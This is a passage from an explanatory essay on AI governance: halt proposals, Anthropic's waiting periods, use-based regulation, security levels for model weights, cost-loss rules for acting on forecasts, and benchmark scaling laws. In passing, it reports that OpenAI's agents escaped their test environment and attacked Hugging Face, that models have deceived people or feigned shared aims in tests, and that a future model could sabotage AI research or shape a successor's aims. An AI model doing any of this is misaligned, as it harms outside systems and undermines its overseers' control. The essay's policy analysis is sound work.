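Some people think that neither a forecast nor a test should decide whether a developer may train or release a model, but they disagree about what should. Advocates of a halt want limits that apply before anyone has shown a model to be dangerous, because they expect proof to come too late. Others think a model's abilities are a poor guide to the harm it will do, so they would rather regulate how people use models and strengthen the defences of likely targets.

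### Limits without proof of danger

*Declare and Justify* (2024), by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, sets out the assumptions needed to conclude from a reassuring test result that a model is safe. The testers must have thought of all the important ways the model could cause harm, their tasks must be good stand-ins for the real dangers, and they must succeed in eliciting what the model can do. Forecasting future models requires further assumptions, such as that a model acquires some easier, measurable ability well before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, concluded that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions.

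Small doubts about the three assumptions behind testing add up. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only about 73 per cent. If any of them is false, the test no longer shows that the model is safe, though the model may still be safe.

Barnett and Thiergart therefore want any regulation based on tests to halt development when the tests show unacceptable danger or when the developer can't justify its assumptions. A model that scored 40 against a capability threshold of 80 would have to stay on hold until its developer could show that 40 was close to the best the model could do. Most if-then commitments let work continue while the evidence is unclear, but this rule would stop it. If Barnett and Thiergart are right about the assumptions, the rule would halt development now at most leading companies.

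Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks forecasts are no better. When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures in November 2026, Yudkowsky replied that nobody on Earth had "predicted which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis", a remark Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced on his blog, thezvi. Pachocki had conceded much the same about his own company. Yudkowsky's remark is a strong objection to anyone who claims to know which loss is safe, and a weaker one to forecasts made by other methods. It isn't an objection to testing, since a company can train the model and then see what it does. Yudkowsky's allies would answer that this is too late if the model can do harm during the tests.

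Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, draw the same conclusion about regulators. They argue that judging models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine a model's future dangers, according to a summary in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). They fear that companies would carry on as dangerously as before, "but now with a stamp of approval."

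In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist and permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. Unlike the pause, the permanent ban would require someone to judge particular models, either by forecasting whether a planned model would surpass people or by testing whether a finished one already does.

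A limit on inputs avoids most of this difficulty. Supporters of an international halt have drafted an agreement, to be led by the United States and China, that would cap the computation used in training and restrict dangerous research. Inspectors would verify the cap by tracking AI chips. Whoever sets the cap still has to judge that models below it are safe enough, and better algorithms can make that judgement out of date. But this is one rough forecast for the whole industry, and it can include a wide margin for error.

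Another idea is to apply if-then commitments retroactively. Companies would ask what they would have promised in, say, 2020, and act as if they had promised it. Someone writing then might well have said that development should pause if a model appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done such things, at least in tests. Nobody knows what safeguards would be adequate, so development would stop until safety researchers agreed on them and companies put them in place. Borderline cases would also trigger the pause, because a model would need only to look potentially dangerous.

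The proposal would stop companies from moving a threshold once a model gets close to it, but some of those imagined promises would have been mistaken. An ability that sounded alarming in 2020 may have turned out to do little damage, and a company that has learned this has good reason to revise the threshold. The proposal gives no way to tell such a revision from an excuse. The researchers might also never agree.

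If the advocates of a halt are wrong, a halt could do great harm. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, predicted that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalled that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Even if he is far too optimistic, a needless halt would lead to many deaths. A halt could also last a long time. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, estimated that research alone could easily take decades to bring AI risk management to maturity. He would rather have companies adopt imperfect commitments now and keep revising them.

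The best reply is that a halt can be lifted, but a catastrophe may be irreversible. People could also keep using existing models, including in medicine, during a halt on more powerful ones. Amodei's own views support part of this case. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, but he says current models offer an almost endless supply of insight. If so, researchers would have plenty to study during a halt.

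### A brake set by time

Amodei proposes slowing AI development, partly by making developers wait for fixed periods whether or not anyone has found a danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, he called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes that careful companies can build it safely.

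He had given his reasons in September. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents with similar faults but greater abilities could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a capability forecast, but he uses it to argue for slowing the whole field, not for stopping a particular model.

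Anthropic has begun with two measures of its own. The first is a delay to pretraining of at least six weeks. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January, so the end of the delay depends on a judgement about safeguards as well as a date. Smaller-scale research has continued, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) noted, and will make up for some of the lost time.

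The second measure is the 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help to build its successor. Anthropic exempts safety and security work from the wait. Amodei wants a law that would set the wait at 60 to 90 days and let a government agency extend it considerably. He compares the wait to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

The effect of the wait depends on how fast the cycle is already running. If each model must wait w days before it helps build the next, a chain of models that each help build their successor can have at most 365 / w generations a year, however fast training becomes. A 14-day wait allows 26 generations, well above the pace at which companies now produce them. A 60-day wait allows about six, and a 90-day wait about four. Staff and older models can keep working on the successor during the wait, so the wait delays the successor by less than its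 full length.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called the proposed waits "too fast" and said that progress could still accelerate dramatically under them, Common Dreams reported. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a much longer wait, perhaps nine months after a model finishes training, before companies could use it for AI research. That would allow little more than one link a year and give people more time before any model became able to sabotage AI research or shape its successor's aims to suit its own.

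With a waiting period, the developer doesn't have to predict what a model will be able to do. Someone must still decide whether the new model is enough of an advance over earlier ones for the rule to apply, but that is easier than deciding whether it is dangerous. The length of the wait is a guess about how long people need to understand a new model. If a fault takes six months to find, a 90-day wait is too short.

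Amodei combines the waiting period with the kind of gate that advocates of a halt distrust. The last of the five principles for legislation in his essay would let regulators act directly on the most powerful models. A law could limit the computing power companies use to make models more capable, or it could forbid them to train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. UA.News reported that he prefers the thresholds and would have an agency set them. To block a training run on this basis, the agency would have to estimate the model's abilities before the model existed. Amodei's plan therefore still needs capability forecasts, and the waiting period gives some protection when they are wrong.

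A more practical complaint is that outsiders can't see whether Anthropic keeps its promises. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that the company decides for itself which work counts as safety research during the 14 days. Anthropic had also disclosed the delay in October, as a risk to investors in its stock market prospectus. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the same problem between countries. Satellites could count the missiles that arms treaties limited, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

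Inspectors inside the company could fairly easily check whether it kept to a waiting period, because computer logs would record which jobs used the new model and when. Checking a claim that the model is harmless would be much harder. Anthropic has agreed to admit such inspectors, though Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the companies have not given them the full access they promised.

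There is also some doubt about whether AI research needs slowing yet. Tech Trenches cites METR's finding, after several weeks inside Anthropic, that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI, but most of that came from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone. If companies hold back and the acceleration fades, they will have lost a few months per generation. Researchers at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, would avoid even this delay until there is clearer evidence. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose setting thresholds for dangerous automation of AI research and pushing any company that crosses one to move resources into safer work. This would still require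 detecting the crossing in time.

### Capability as the wrong target

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the premise that a model's abilities should determine what its developer may do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning what it is in a position to change in the world. People decide how much power to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to adapt to it and dangerous uses already face rules and caution.

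Their example of misuse is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that tricks someone into giving up a password. A model that writes the email usually has no way to determine whether it is for a fraud or an ordinary marketing campaign. Making the model worse at writing persuasive emails would hurt honest users too. Email filters, web browsers and account security are better places for defences. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in an earlier essay that safety is not a property of a model, since whether an output is harmful depends on who has it and what they do with it.

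The same reasoning applies to hacking. Two countries might each face a model with the same score on a test of finding software flaws. In one, defenders get the model a month early and repair the worst flaws, and in the other, attackers get it first. A capability threshold would lead to the same decision in both countries, although the danger is very different.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, reach a similar conclusion about models by a different argument. They note that a system's abilities and risks increasingly come from the software around the model and the computing power used to run it, so a rule based only on the model, or on the computation that trained it, may soon be out of date. They want the law to cover the large companies that develop the most powerful systems, much as financial regulation covers firms whose products change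 quickly. Such a law could still include gates, since a regulator could require these companies to test their systems.

Ball's later plan, in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, goes further. It would leave AI development unregulated, rely on the courts to compensate people for harm that has already happened, and require large developers to publish how they test for and reduce serious risks. It would also bar states from passing certain kinds of AI law for three years.

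Amodei argues, in response to plans of this kind, that liability is necessary but not enough. A court can order a company to pay for a fraud or a faulty product, but it can't repair the damage from an engineered pandemic, and no company could pay for that damage. A company may also take too much risk if its losses stop at bankruptcy.

The attack on Hugging Face is the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor, because no customer had decided to give the models power. They could fairly reply that this was a failure of control, since OpenAI ran the agents in an environment they could escape, and that the remedy is better isolation and monitoring. But how much isolation an agent needs depends on how good it is at escaping, so a company can't design the test environment without some estimate of the model's abilities. For a new model, that estimate has to come before the test.

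If this case is wrong, and dangerous abilities arrive faster than defences improve, nothing would be in place to stop the next training run, and companies would learn of the danger from an incident. This matters most for models whose weights are public and for biological weapons, where vaccines and other defences take a long time to prepare.

Their best reply is that defences work against models from any source. Holding back a model in California does nothing about one trained abroad or a stolen copy, but a repaired software flaw stays repaired whoever attacks it. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience. They prefer it to keeping powerful models in a few hands, which would fail badly if one of the holders made a mistake. In a 2025 follow-up, they stressed that calling AI normal does not mean its effects are predictable. A government that strengthens many defences at once doesn't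 have to know which danger will come first.

Hospitals, banks and software companies need months or years to prepare for new AI capabilities, so they too depend on forecasts of roughly what models will be able to do and when. But they can act on much less accurate forecasts than developers need for deciding to hold back training or release. A bank that strengthens its security a year too early because of a false alarm has spent some money and has better security, while a developer that cancels a training run because of the same false alarm loses the model.

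## How accurate and how early a forecast would have to be

Forecasts used to decide whether to hold back a model have to come early enough for the developer to build safeguards. They also have to be right often enough to do better than a simple rule that ignores forecasts, such as protecting every training run or protecting none. How often that is depends on how serious the mistakes are.

### How long the safeguards take

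A forecast is early enough if it leaves the company time to decide and to build the safeguard that takes longest. Each gate requires different safeguards, so the same forecast can be early enough for one gate and years too late for another.

Before release, the company needs safeguards against customer misuse, such as filters that block dangerous requests, identity checks, and staff who watch for abuse. Companies publish little about how long these take to set up. They can develop most of them on an existing model and reuse them for the next one, so weeks or months is a reasonable guess once a first version exists. The first version will take longer, partly because the company has to hire and train people.

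During post-training, the company needs sealed test environments and close monitoring of its AI agents. The best hint about how long this work takes is Anthropic's current delay of at least six weeks, which is partly for work of this kind.

Internal use also requires protection against thieves and disloyal employees. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the think tank RAND, sorted security into five levels by the attackers a system could probably stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 stops cybercrime gangs and insiders, and level 5 stops most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The report also listed urgent measures, including keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access and paying outside experts to attack the defences. Nevo and colleagues thought a company could put most of these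 in place within about a year if it made them a priority.

About a year later, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), no company had reached level 3. Outsiders can't easily check this claim, because companies keep the details of their security secret. If the claim is right, companies were moving more slowly than the estimate allowed. Small developers may find level 3 especially hard to reach. Painter recalled hearing that a firm of 30 people, enough to compete with the leaders, might have to stop its research and put everyone on security.

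Protection against theft by states needs the longest lead time. A company that expects states to try to steal its next model needs level 5 protection by the time the first useful checkpoint exists. Nevo and colleagues suggested the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and install, and RAND judged that nobody could reach level 5 at the time. Sella Nevo, the lead author, later proposed a government-led programme of two to three years. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, he wrote that the United States was still "years away" from being able to protect AI systems against hostile states, and he put the cost of secure data centres at tens of billions of dollars.

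Much of this work is slow because it involves buildings and chips. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft technical standard for defending against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. A company following it would train its models on a network with no outside connection, in buildings shielded to keep radio signals from leaking out. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold the model weights, so that a thief who broke in still couldn't copy them. The AI chips would need security features that take years to develop, and the company would have to ask the manufacturer for them before the chip design was settled. The limit on outgoing data may also make it impossible to train one model across distant sites, so the company would have to consider it before choosing where to build.

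Protecting the weights may not be enough, because a state could also steal the methods used to train them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a few lines of code or a brief conversation can give away such a method. Guarding the most valuable methods against capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive staff vetting, and restrictions on travel and remote work. Some of these measures might take years to prepare and need government help.

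All of these estimates are uncertain, especially for the highest levels. RAND interviewed more than 30 security and AI experts. Some thought the measures for level 3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operations. A company needs about a year's notice if the first group is right, but no amount of notice would be enough if the second group is.

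| Gate | Safeguards that must be ready | Time to build |
|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | Protection of weights and training methods against states | Two to five years, or three to six months if the company has already done the slow work |
| During post-training | Sealed test environments, monitoring of agents | At least six weeks, judging by Anthropic's delay |
| Before internal use | Restricted access, insider-threat programme, defences against criminal gangs | About a year for most measures |
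| Before release | Misuse filters, identity checks, monitoring of customers | Probably weeks or months |

Leading developers often release models only weeks apart, though many of these are further post-training of the same base model. Abilities can also change quickly, as the hacking scores of OpenAI's models did in 2025. A forecast one model ahead may therefore give only weeks of notice, which is enough for most misuse filters. A year-long security programme would require forecasting several models ahead, across a ten- to thirtyfold growth in effective compute. Protection against states could take longer to build than anyone can forecast.

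Companies could shorten the notice they need by doing the slow work in advance. Thiergart and colleagues want developers, by 2028 or 2029, to be able to reach security level 5 within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, which describes the same project, gives three to six months. Forecasts would then be needed only about six months ahead. But companies would have to start on the buildings and chips without knowing which model will need them. The institute thinks that, on the current path, AI will probably reach the thresholds for automating AI research before anyone reaches level 5.

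A late warning need not lead to a theft, because the company can delay the training run until the safeguards are ready. If the safeguards take three years to build and the warning comes six months before the run, a company that keeps its promise waits two and a half years while its competitors continue. An earlier warning would have let it build the same safeguards while its other work went on.

### When a probability is high enough to act on

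Weather forecasters have a rule for deciding whether to act on an uncertain warning. Suppose frost would destroy a fruit grower's crop, worth $10,000, and protecting it for the night costs $1,000. If she protects it, she pays $1,000 whatever happens. If she doesn't, her average loss is the probability of frost times $10,000. She should therefore protect the crop when the probability of frost is above 10 per cent. In general, a person should act when

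p > C / L,

where p is the probability of the event, C is the cost of acting, and L is the loss that acting would prevent. This is the cost-loss rule. According to Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, a ratio of one to ten is typical for people who use weather warnings.

For an AI developer, the event is a training run that produces a model above a capability threshold. C is the cost of the gate, mostly the delay and the extra safeguards. L is the harm the gate prevents, averaged over all unprotected crossings, including the many that might do no harm. If C is a hundredth of L, the developer should apply the gate whenever the probability of a crossing is above 1 per cent. A company that instead waited until a crossing was more likely than not would be acting at a probability 50 times too high. Developers could use this rule to set the probability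 that OpenAI's policies left open.

L includes only harm that the gate would prevent. If a less careful competitor would soon train an equally dangerous model, holding back one run prevents less harm. If it prevents half as much, the probability needed to justify the gate doubles. Anthropic's reason for no longer promising to pause on its own is partly an argument that L is smaller than it looks.

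### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose developers do 100 training runs, 5 of which would cross a threshold. A gate delays a run while the company adds safeguards, and then the run goes ahead. The gate causes a loss of 1 unit but prevents an average loss of 100 if the run would have crossed the threshold. One forecaster warns of 90 per cent of the crossings and another warns of 70 per cent. Each also raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of the 95 safe runs.

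| Policy | Gates | Missed crossings | Cost of gates | Loss from misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate every run | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Gate no run | 0 | 5 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Follow the 90 per cent forecaster | 14 | 0.5 | 14 | 50 | 64 |
| Follow the 70 per cent forecaster | 13 | 1.5 | 13 | 150 | 163 |

Following the better forecaster saves 36 units compared with gating every run. Following the other is much better than nothing, but worse than ignoring forecasts and gating every run.

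Stephenson gives a formula for the general case. Let N be the number of runs, s the share that would cross (the base rate), H the share of crossings the forecaster warns of (the hit rate), and F the share of safe runs on which she raises a false alarm. The expected total is

N × [sL − s(L − C)H + (1 − s)CF].

With the figures in the example, this comes to 500 − 495H + 95F. If F is 0.1, the total equals 100, the cost of gating every run, when H is 0.827. A forecaster with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 therefore has to warn of about 83 per cent of crossings before a developer should rely on her.

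Raising the hit rate by one percentage point lowers the total by about 5 units, while raising the false-alarm rate by one point adds about 1, so the developer should tolerate many false alarms. With the 90 per cent forecaster, 9.5 of the 14 alarms are false, or about two in three. A more cautious forecaster might warn of 98 per cent of crossings but also raise false alarms on 40 per cent of safe runs. Nearly nine in ten of her alarms would be false, but the total would fall from 64 to about 53.

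An ordinary accuracy score would rank these forecasters in the wrong order. Someone who called every run safe would be right 95 times in 100 but would cost the developer 500, while the 90 per cent forecaster would be right only 90 times in 100. *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, argues that a single score can't measure what a forecast is worth to different users. Its value also depends on how common the event is and on the user's costs.

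Only warnings that come in time count towards the 83 per cent. Suppose the better forecaster's warnings come too late in one case out of ten and the developer goes ahead without the safeguards. The forecaster then gives useful warning of only 81 per cent of crossings, and the total rises from 64 to 109, slightly worse than gating every run. Much the same happens if managers ignore one alarm in ten because so many earlier ones were false, so false alarms can do more harm than the formula shows.

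### How the answer moves with the costs

People who disagree about holding back models also disagree about C and L. The next table uses the same 100 runs and two forecasters but changes C and L. The last column shows the hit rate above which a forecaster with 10 per cent false alarms beats the better of the two simple rules.

| Cost of a gate | Loss from a miss | Gate every run | Gate no run | 90 per cent forecaster | 70 per cent forecaster | Hit rate needed |
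|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 50,000 | 5,014 | 15,013 | 99.8% |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 500 | 64 | 163 | 83% |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 500 | 120 | 215 | 10% |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 500 | 190 | 280 | 21% |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 500 | 470 | 540 | 81% |

Someone who thinks an unprotected crossing could kill everyone is in the first row, or well above it. At those stakes even an excellent forecaster misses too much, so the developer should gate every run. People who want a halt hold a position close to this, although they would consider a gate that only adds safeguards too weak. Someone who thinks delay is very harmful is near the bottom, where a forecaster has to be good just to be better than doing nothing. Amodei's estimate of the lives that faster medical research could save would, if correct, move the harm from a long delay in this direction.

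Forecasts are most useful between these extremes. A guide to forecast verification from CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, notes that a forecast is most valuable when the cost-loss ratio equals the base rate. In the table, this is the row where a gate costs 5, because 5 runs in 100 cross. The two simple rules are equally bad in that row, and even the 70 per cent forecaster cuts the total by more than half.

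How likely a crossing must be to justify a delay depends heavily on how often crossings lead to disaster. Suppose a delay costs a developer $1 billion. If one unprotected crossing in ten leads to a disaster costing $100 billion, the average loss is $10 billion, and the developer should delay when the probability of a crossing exceeds 10 per cent. If only one in a hundred does, the average loss is $1 billion, and a delay saves no more than it costs even when a crossing is certain. The disagreement between those who fear dangerous models and those who, like Narayanan and Kapoor, trust in defences elsewhere is largely about that rate, which a better forecast of what a model can do would not settle.

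Bengio and colleagues call a related choice the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The example leaves out entrenchment because it treats the loss from each gate as one-time. If a false alarm led to a permanent rule, C would be much larger than the loss from one delay.

The base rate matters as much as the costs. Suppose only 1 run in 1,000 crosses, while a gate still costs 1 and a miss still costs 100. Over 1,000 runs, gating none costs 100 and following the 90 per cent forecaster costs about 111. She usually catches the one crossing, but her false alarms on about 100 safe runs cost more than that saves. Stephenson shows that for very rare events a forecaster reduces the average loss only if she issues warnings much less often than the events occur.

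Average loss may be the wrong measure when one loss could be ruinous. Stephenson also worked out how a user should limit the damage in an unusually bad period. In his example, a hazard strikes on one day in 30 and protection costs a tenth of the loss. The user should accept false alarms on 8 per cent of safe days to keep the average loss low, but on 23 per cent to limit the loss in a bad month. By his formula, the higher rate raises the share of events the user prepares for from a little under half to about three quarters. A developer or government that worries mainly about catastrophe would similarly want more alarms than the cost-loss rule recommends.

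### Checking forecasts of rare events

These calculations assume that the developer knows which forecaster has a 90 per cent hit rate and which has a 70 per cent hit rate. With 5 crossings in 100 runs, it would be hard to tell them apart. The 70 per cent forecaster has a 17 per cent chance of warning of all five, and the 90 per cent forecaster has a 41 per cent chance of missing at least one. To be 95 per cent confident that a forecaster beats the break-even rate of 83 per cent, the developer would need to see it warn of about 16 crossings in a row, which would take around 320 runs. If the whole industry trained 20 leading models a year, that would take 16 years, and the 90 per cent forecaster would still have less than a one in five chance of warning of all 16.

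Checking the probabilities themselves is no easier. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 runs a 0.5 per cent chance of crossing when the true chance is 2 per cent. If gating a run costs 1 and an ungated crossing loses 100, the company should gate every run, but on her advice it gates none. Yet there is a 13 per cent chance that no run crosses and her record looks perfect. A single crossing would also fit her forecast reasonably well.

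AI development adds difficulties that weather forecasters mostly avoid. Stephenson assumes a constant base rate and independent events, and he notes that this is a good approximation only over short periods. Each company first crosses a threshold only once, and most of its later models will be above it too. Training runs at different companies are also related, because they use similar chips and methods. The 16 crossings would therefore contain less information than 16 separate frosts. By the time they had all happened, developers might be training models so differently that the old record was irrelevant.

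Developers can still learn more from each run than they do now. If a gate adds safeguards and then lets the run proceed, the company can test the finished model to see whether the forecast that triggered the gate was right. Forecasters can also give a probability for every run, including those they consider safe, and companies can pool the results. Forecasts of a warning level will produce more cases than forecasts of a capability threshold, since models reach the warning level first. But Stephenson points out that hit rates in weather forecasting typically fall towards zero as events become more extreme, so a good record at the warning level may overstate how well the same forecaster would do at the capability threshold.

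## Predicting benchmark scores from other benchmarks and from compute

The simplest forecast goes straight from the computation planned for a training run to a benchmark score. Unlike loss, a score has a floor at guessing and a ceiling at 100 per cent, so a power law doesn't fit it. David Owen found in 2024 that an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve, was the most accurate way to relate scores to computation, according to Kearns (2025) in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Its basic form is

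score = σ(x), where x = α + β log C and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>).

Here C is the training computation, and α and β are constants that the forecaster estimates from existing models. The function σ turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. The predicted score is 50 per cent when x is 0, 88 per cent when x is 2, and 98 per cent when x is 4. Each tenfold increase in computation adds the same amount to x, which changes the score a lot in the middle of the curve and very little near the ends.

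For multiple-choice tests, Owen set the bottom of the curve at the score that guessing would give. He also adjusted the computation figures, because developers often train a fairly small model on a great deal of data so that it is cheaper to run afterwards. For each model, he counted only the least computation that would have reached the same loss (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*).

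With these corrections he could predict a model's combined score over many tasks, but not its scores on individual tasks. This is a serious limitation for a gate, which usually depends on a particular skill such as hacking. Kearns found the same unevenness in 4,395 open models and 19 reasoning tasks, using the number of parameters instead of computation. Size explained between 12 and 52 per cent of the variation in scores, depending on the task.

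Developers differ in how much ability they get from the same amount of computation. In the data from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), the largest BLOOM model used nearly four times as much computation as Qwen-7B, but it scored 31 per cent on a broad test of knowledge and Qwen-7B scored 60 per cent.

### Observational scaling laws

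Ruan and colleagues proposed measuring a model's scale by how well it does on standard benchmarks. They called the resulting curves observational scaling laws because a forecaster can fit them to models that other people have already trained.

They started with a table of 77 models' scores on eight benchmarks. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes. The benchmarks tested knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and understanding of several languages.

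They then used principal component analysis to reduce the number of columns in the table. A principal component is a weighted sum of the columns. The analysis picks the weights of the first component to capture as much as possible of the variation between models, and those of each further component to capture as much as possible of what is left. The first component, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, captured nearly 80 per cent of the variation. Adding one for mathematics and coding and another mostly for programming brought this to about 97 per cent. For each model, these three numbers, called the capability vector, could therefore replace the eight scores.

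To predict a score on some other test, the target, they put the capability vector into the logistic curve in place of computation:

x = α + β<sub>1</sub>S<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>S<sub>2</sub> + β<sub>3</sub>S<sub>3</sub>,

where S<sub>1</sub>, S<sub>2</sub> and S<sub>3</sub> are the components. They estimated the constants from models whose target scores they knew and used the same constants for every family.

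In this invented example, a forecaster uses two benchmarks, knowledge and coding, and two components. The older models average 50 per cent on knowledge and 30 per cent on coding, and the forecaster measures each new score as its difference from the average for that benchmark. The general component is 0.6 × knowledge + 0.8 × coding, and the coding component is 0.6 × coding − 0.8 × knowledge. The target is a test of AI agents, and the older models' results on it give x = −1 + 6 × general component + 5 × coding component.

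| Model | Knowledge | Coding | General component | Coding component | x | Predicted agent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40% | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.3 | 43% |
| B | 54% | 52% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 67% |

The models are equally good in general, but B should be a much better agent because it is better at coding. Ruan and colleagues found something similar in real data, where programming skill had a large weight in predicting scores on two agent benchmarks, AgentBench and AgentBoard.

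Ruan and colleagues also converted x back into computation by estimating how much a model from a reference family would have needed to do as well. If x = log<sub>10</sub> C − 24.3 in the reference family, model A matches a reference model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations and model B matches one trained with 10<sup>25</sup>. They used Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, as the reference.

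On this reading, a smooth curve can still be steep. In the fitted curve for three-digit subtraction, each tenfold increase in Llama-2-equivalent computation adds 5.5 to x, so a fourfold increase takes a model from 10 per cent to about 75 per cent. Anthropic used to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, so a model's score could have risen that much between two tests. On AgentBench, a tenfold increase adds only about 1 to x, so a fourfold increase takes a model from 10 per cent to about 17 per cent.

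A steep curve also magnifies forecasting errors. A forecaster who is wrong by a factor of two about the computation needed for subtraction would predict 50 per cent accuracy for a model that actually gets 84 or 16 per cent.

### Tests on held-out models

Ruan and colleagues fitted most of their curves to the 47 models that used no more computation than the smallest Llama 2 model, and tested them on the other 30. They chose tasks that earlier researchers had described as emergent, including unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and multiplying two-digit numbers. For the arithmetic tasks they cut the training set further, because many of the models in it already had nearly perfect scores.

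The capability vector predicted the larger models' scores much better than computation or size did, even when most of the models in the training set scored barely above guessing. This is good evidence that some emergence is only a steep curve measured at too few points. The researchers published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models. The predictions did well on the emergent tasks but were somewhat off for school mathematics problems when the models answered without step-by-step reasoning.

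Their results on agents were more mixed. They held out the best tenth of models, which included GPT-4, and predicted its scores accurately from weaker models. When they instead tested on a fifth of the models on AgentBench, the predictions were somewhat too low. Underprediction is the more dangerous error for a gate because it leads to misses.

All these predictions need the new model's scores on other benchmarks, so a developer can't use them to decide whether to start pretraining. It could instead train several small models of the planned family and extrapolate from their compute, but Ruan and colleagues got unreliable results from this. They found that a forecaster typically needs at least five models from the same family. They tried it with two families, on two tasks each, and for each family the extrapolation was accurate on one task and wrong on the other.

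The method is more useful once training is under way. A company could run cheap standard benchmarks on a checkpoint and use the scores to estimate whether a full assessment is urgent. It would need full assessments of perhaps 10 to 20 earlier models to fit the curve. Ruan and colleagues got nearly the same curves from 12 selected models as from all 47, though models picked at random gave much worse results.

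Kearns ran a harder test of extrapolation. He hid each of his 19 tasks in turn and computed the components from the other 18. He then fitted the logistic curve to the 80 per cent of models that scored lowest on the hidden task and predicted the scores of the top 20 per cent. The table gives the average squared error on scores transformed to make the curve a straight line.

| Predictor | Error on the models used for fitting | Error on the top fifth |
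|---|---|---|
| Model size alone | 1.70 | 3.56 |
| Observational scaling law | 0.91 | 1.47 |
| Kearns's own model | 0.86 | 1.16 |

Observational scaling laws predicted scores much better than model size did, but their error rose by about 60 per cent on models better than any in the fitting set. Two of the 19 tasks accounted for more than half the total error. The error on the worst-predicted task, which asks about the timing of events, was roughly 100 times the error on the best-predicted task, which asks about penguins listed in a table. A developer who relied on the average error would not know that the forecast for a particular skill was so poor.

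Kearns's own model gives each benchmark its own measurement error and lets an AI model's size affect its abilities directly. It had a lower average error than observational scaling laws, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). His criticism of the older method is more convincing than his evidence for the new one. The main component explained at least 73 per cent of the variation in every trial, and he thinks it mostly reflects model size. If so, the forecast nearly assumes that bigger models are better at everything, and it will be least reliable for skills that depend on special training data.

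Other researchers have tried to drop the assumption of a fixed curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's later scores from its earlier ones and its loss on individual tokens. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 per cent, compared with 3.56 per cent for logistic curves, and it also worked on model families that were not in its training data. However, it still needs a record of the model's earlier scores, and an average over 66 tasks can hide a large error on one of them. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses a statistical model that allows for systematic differences between model families and for correlations between benchmarks.

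### Worn-out and leaked benchmarks

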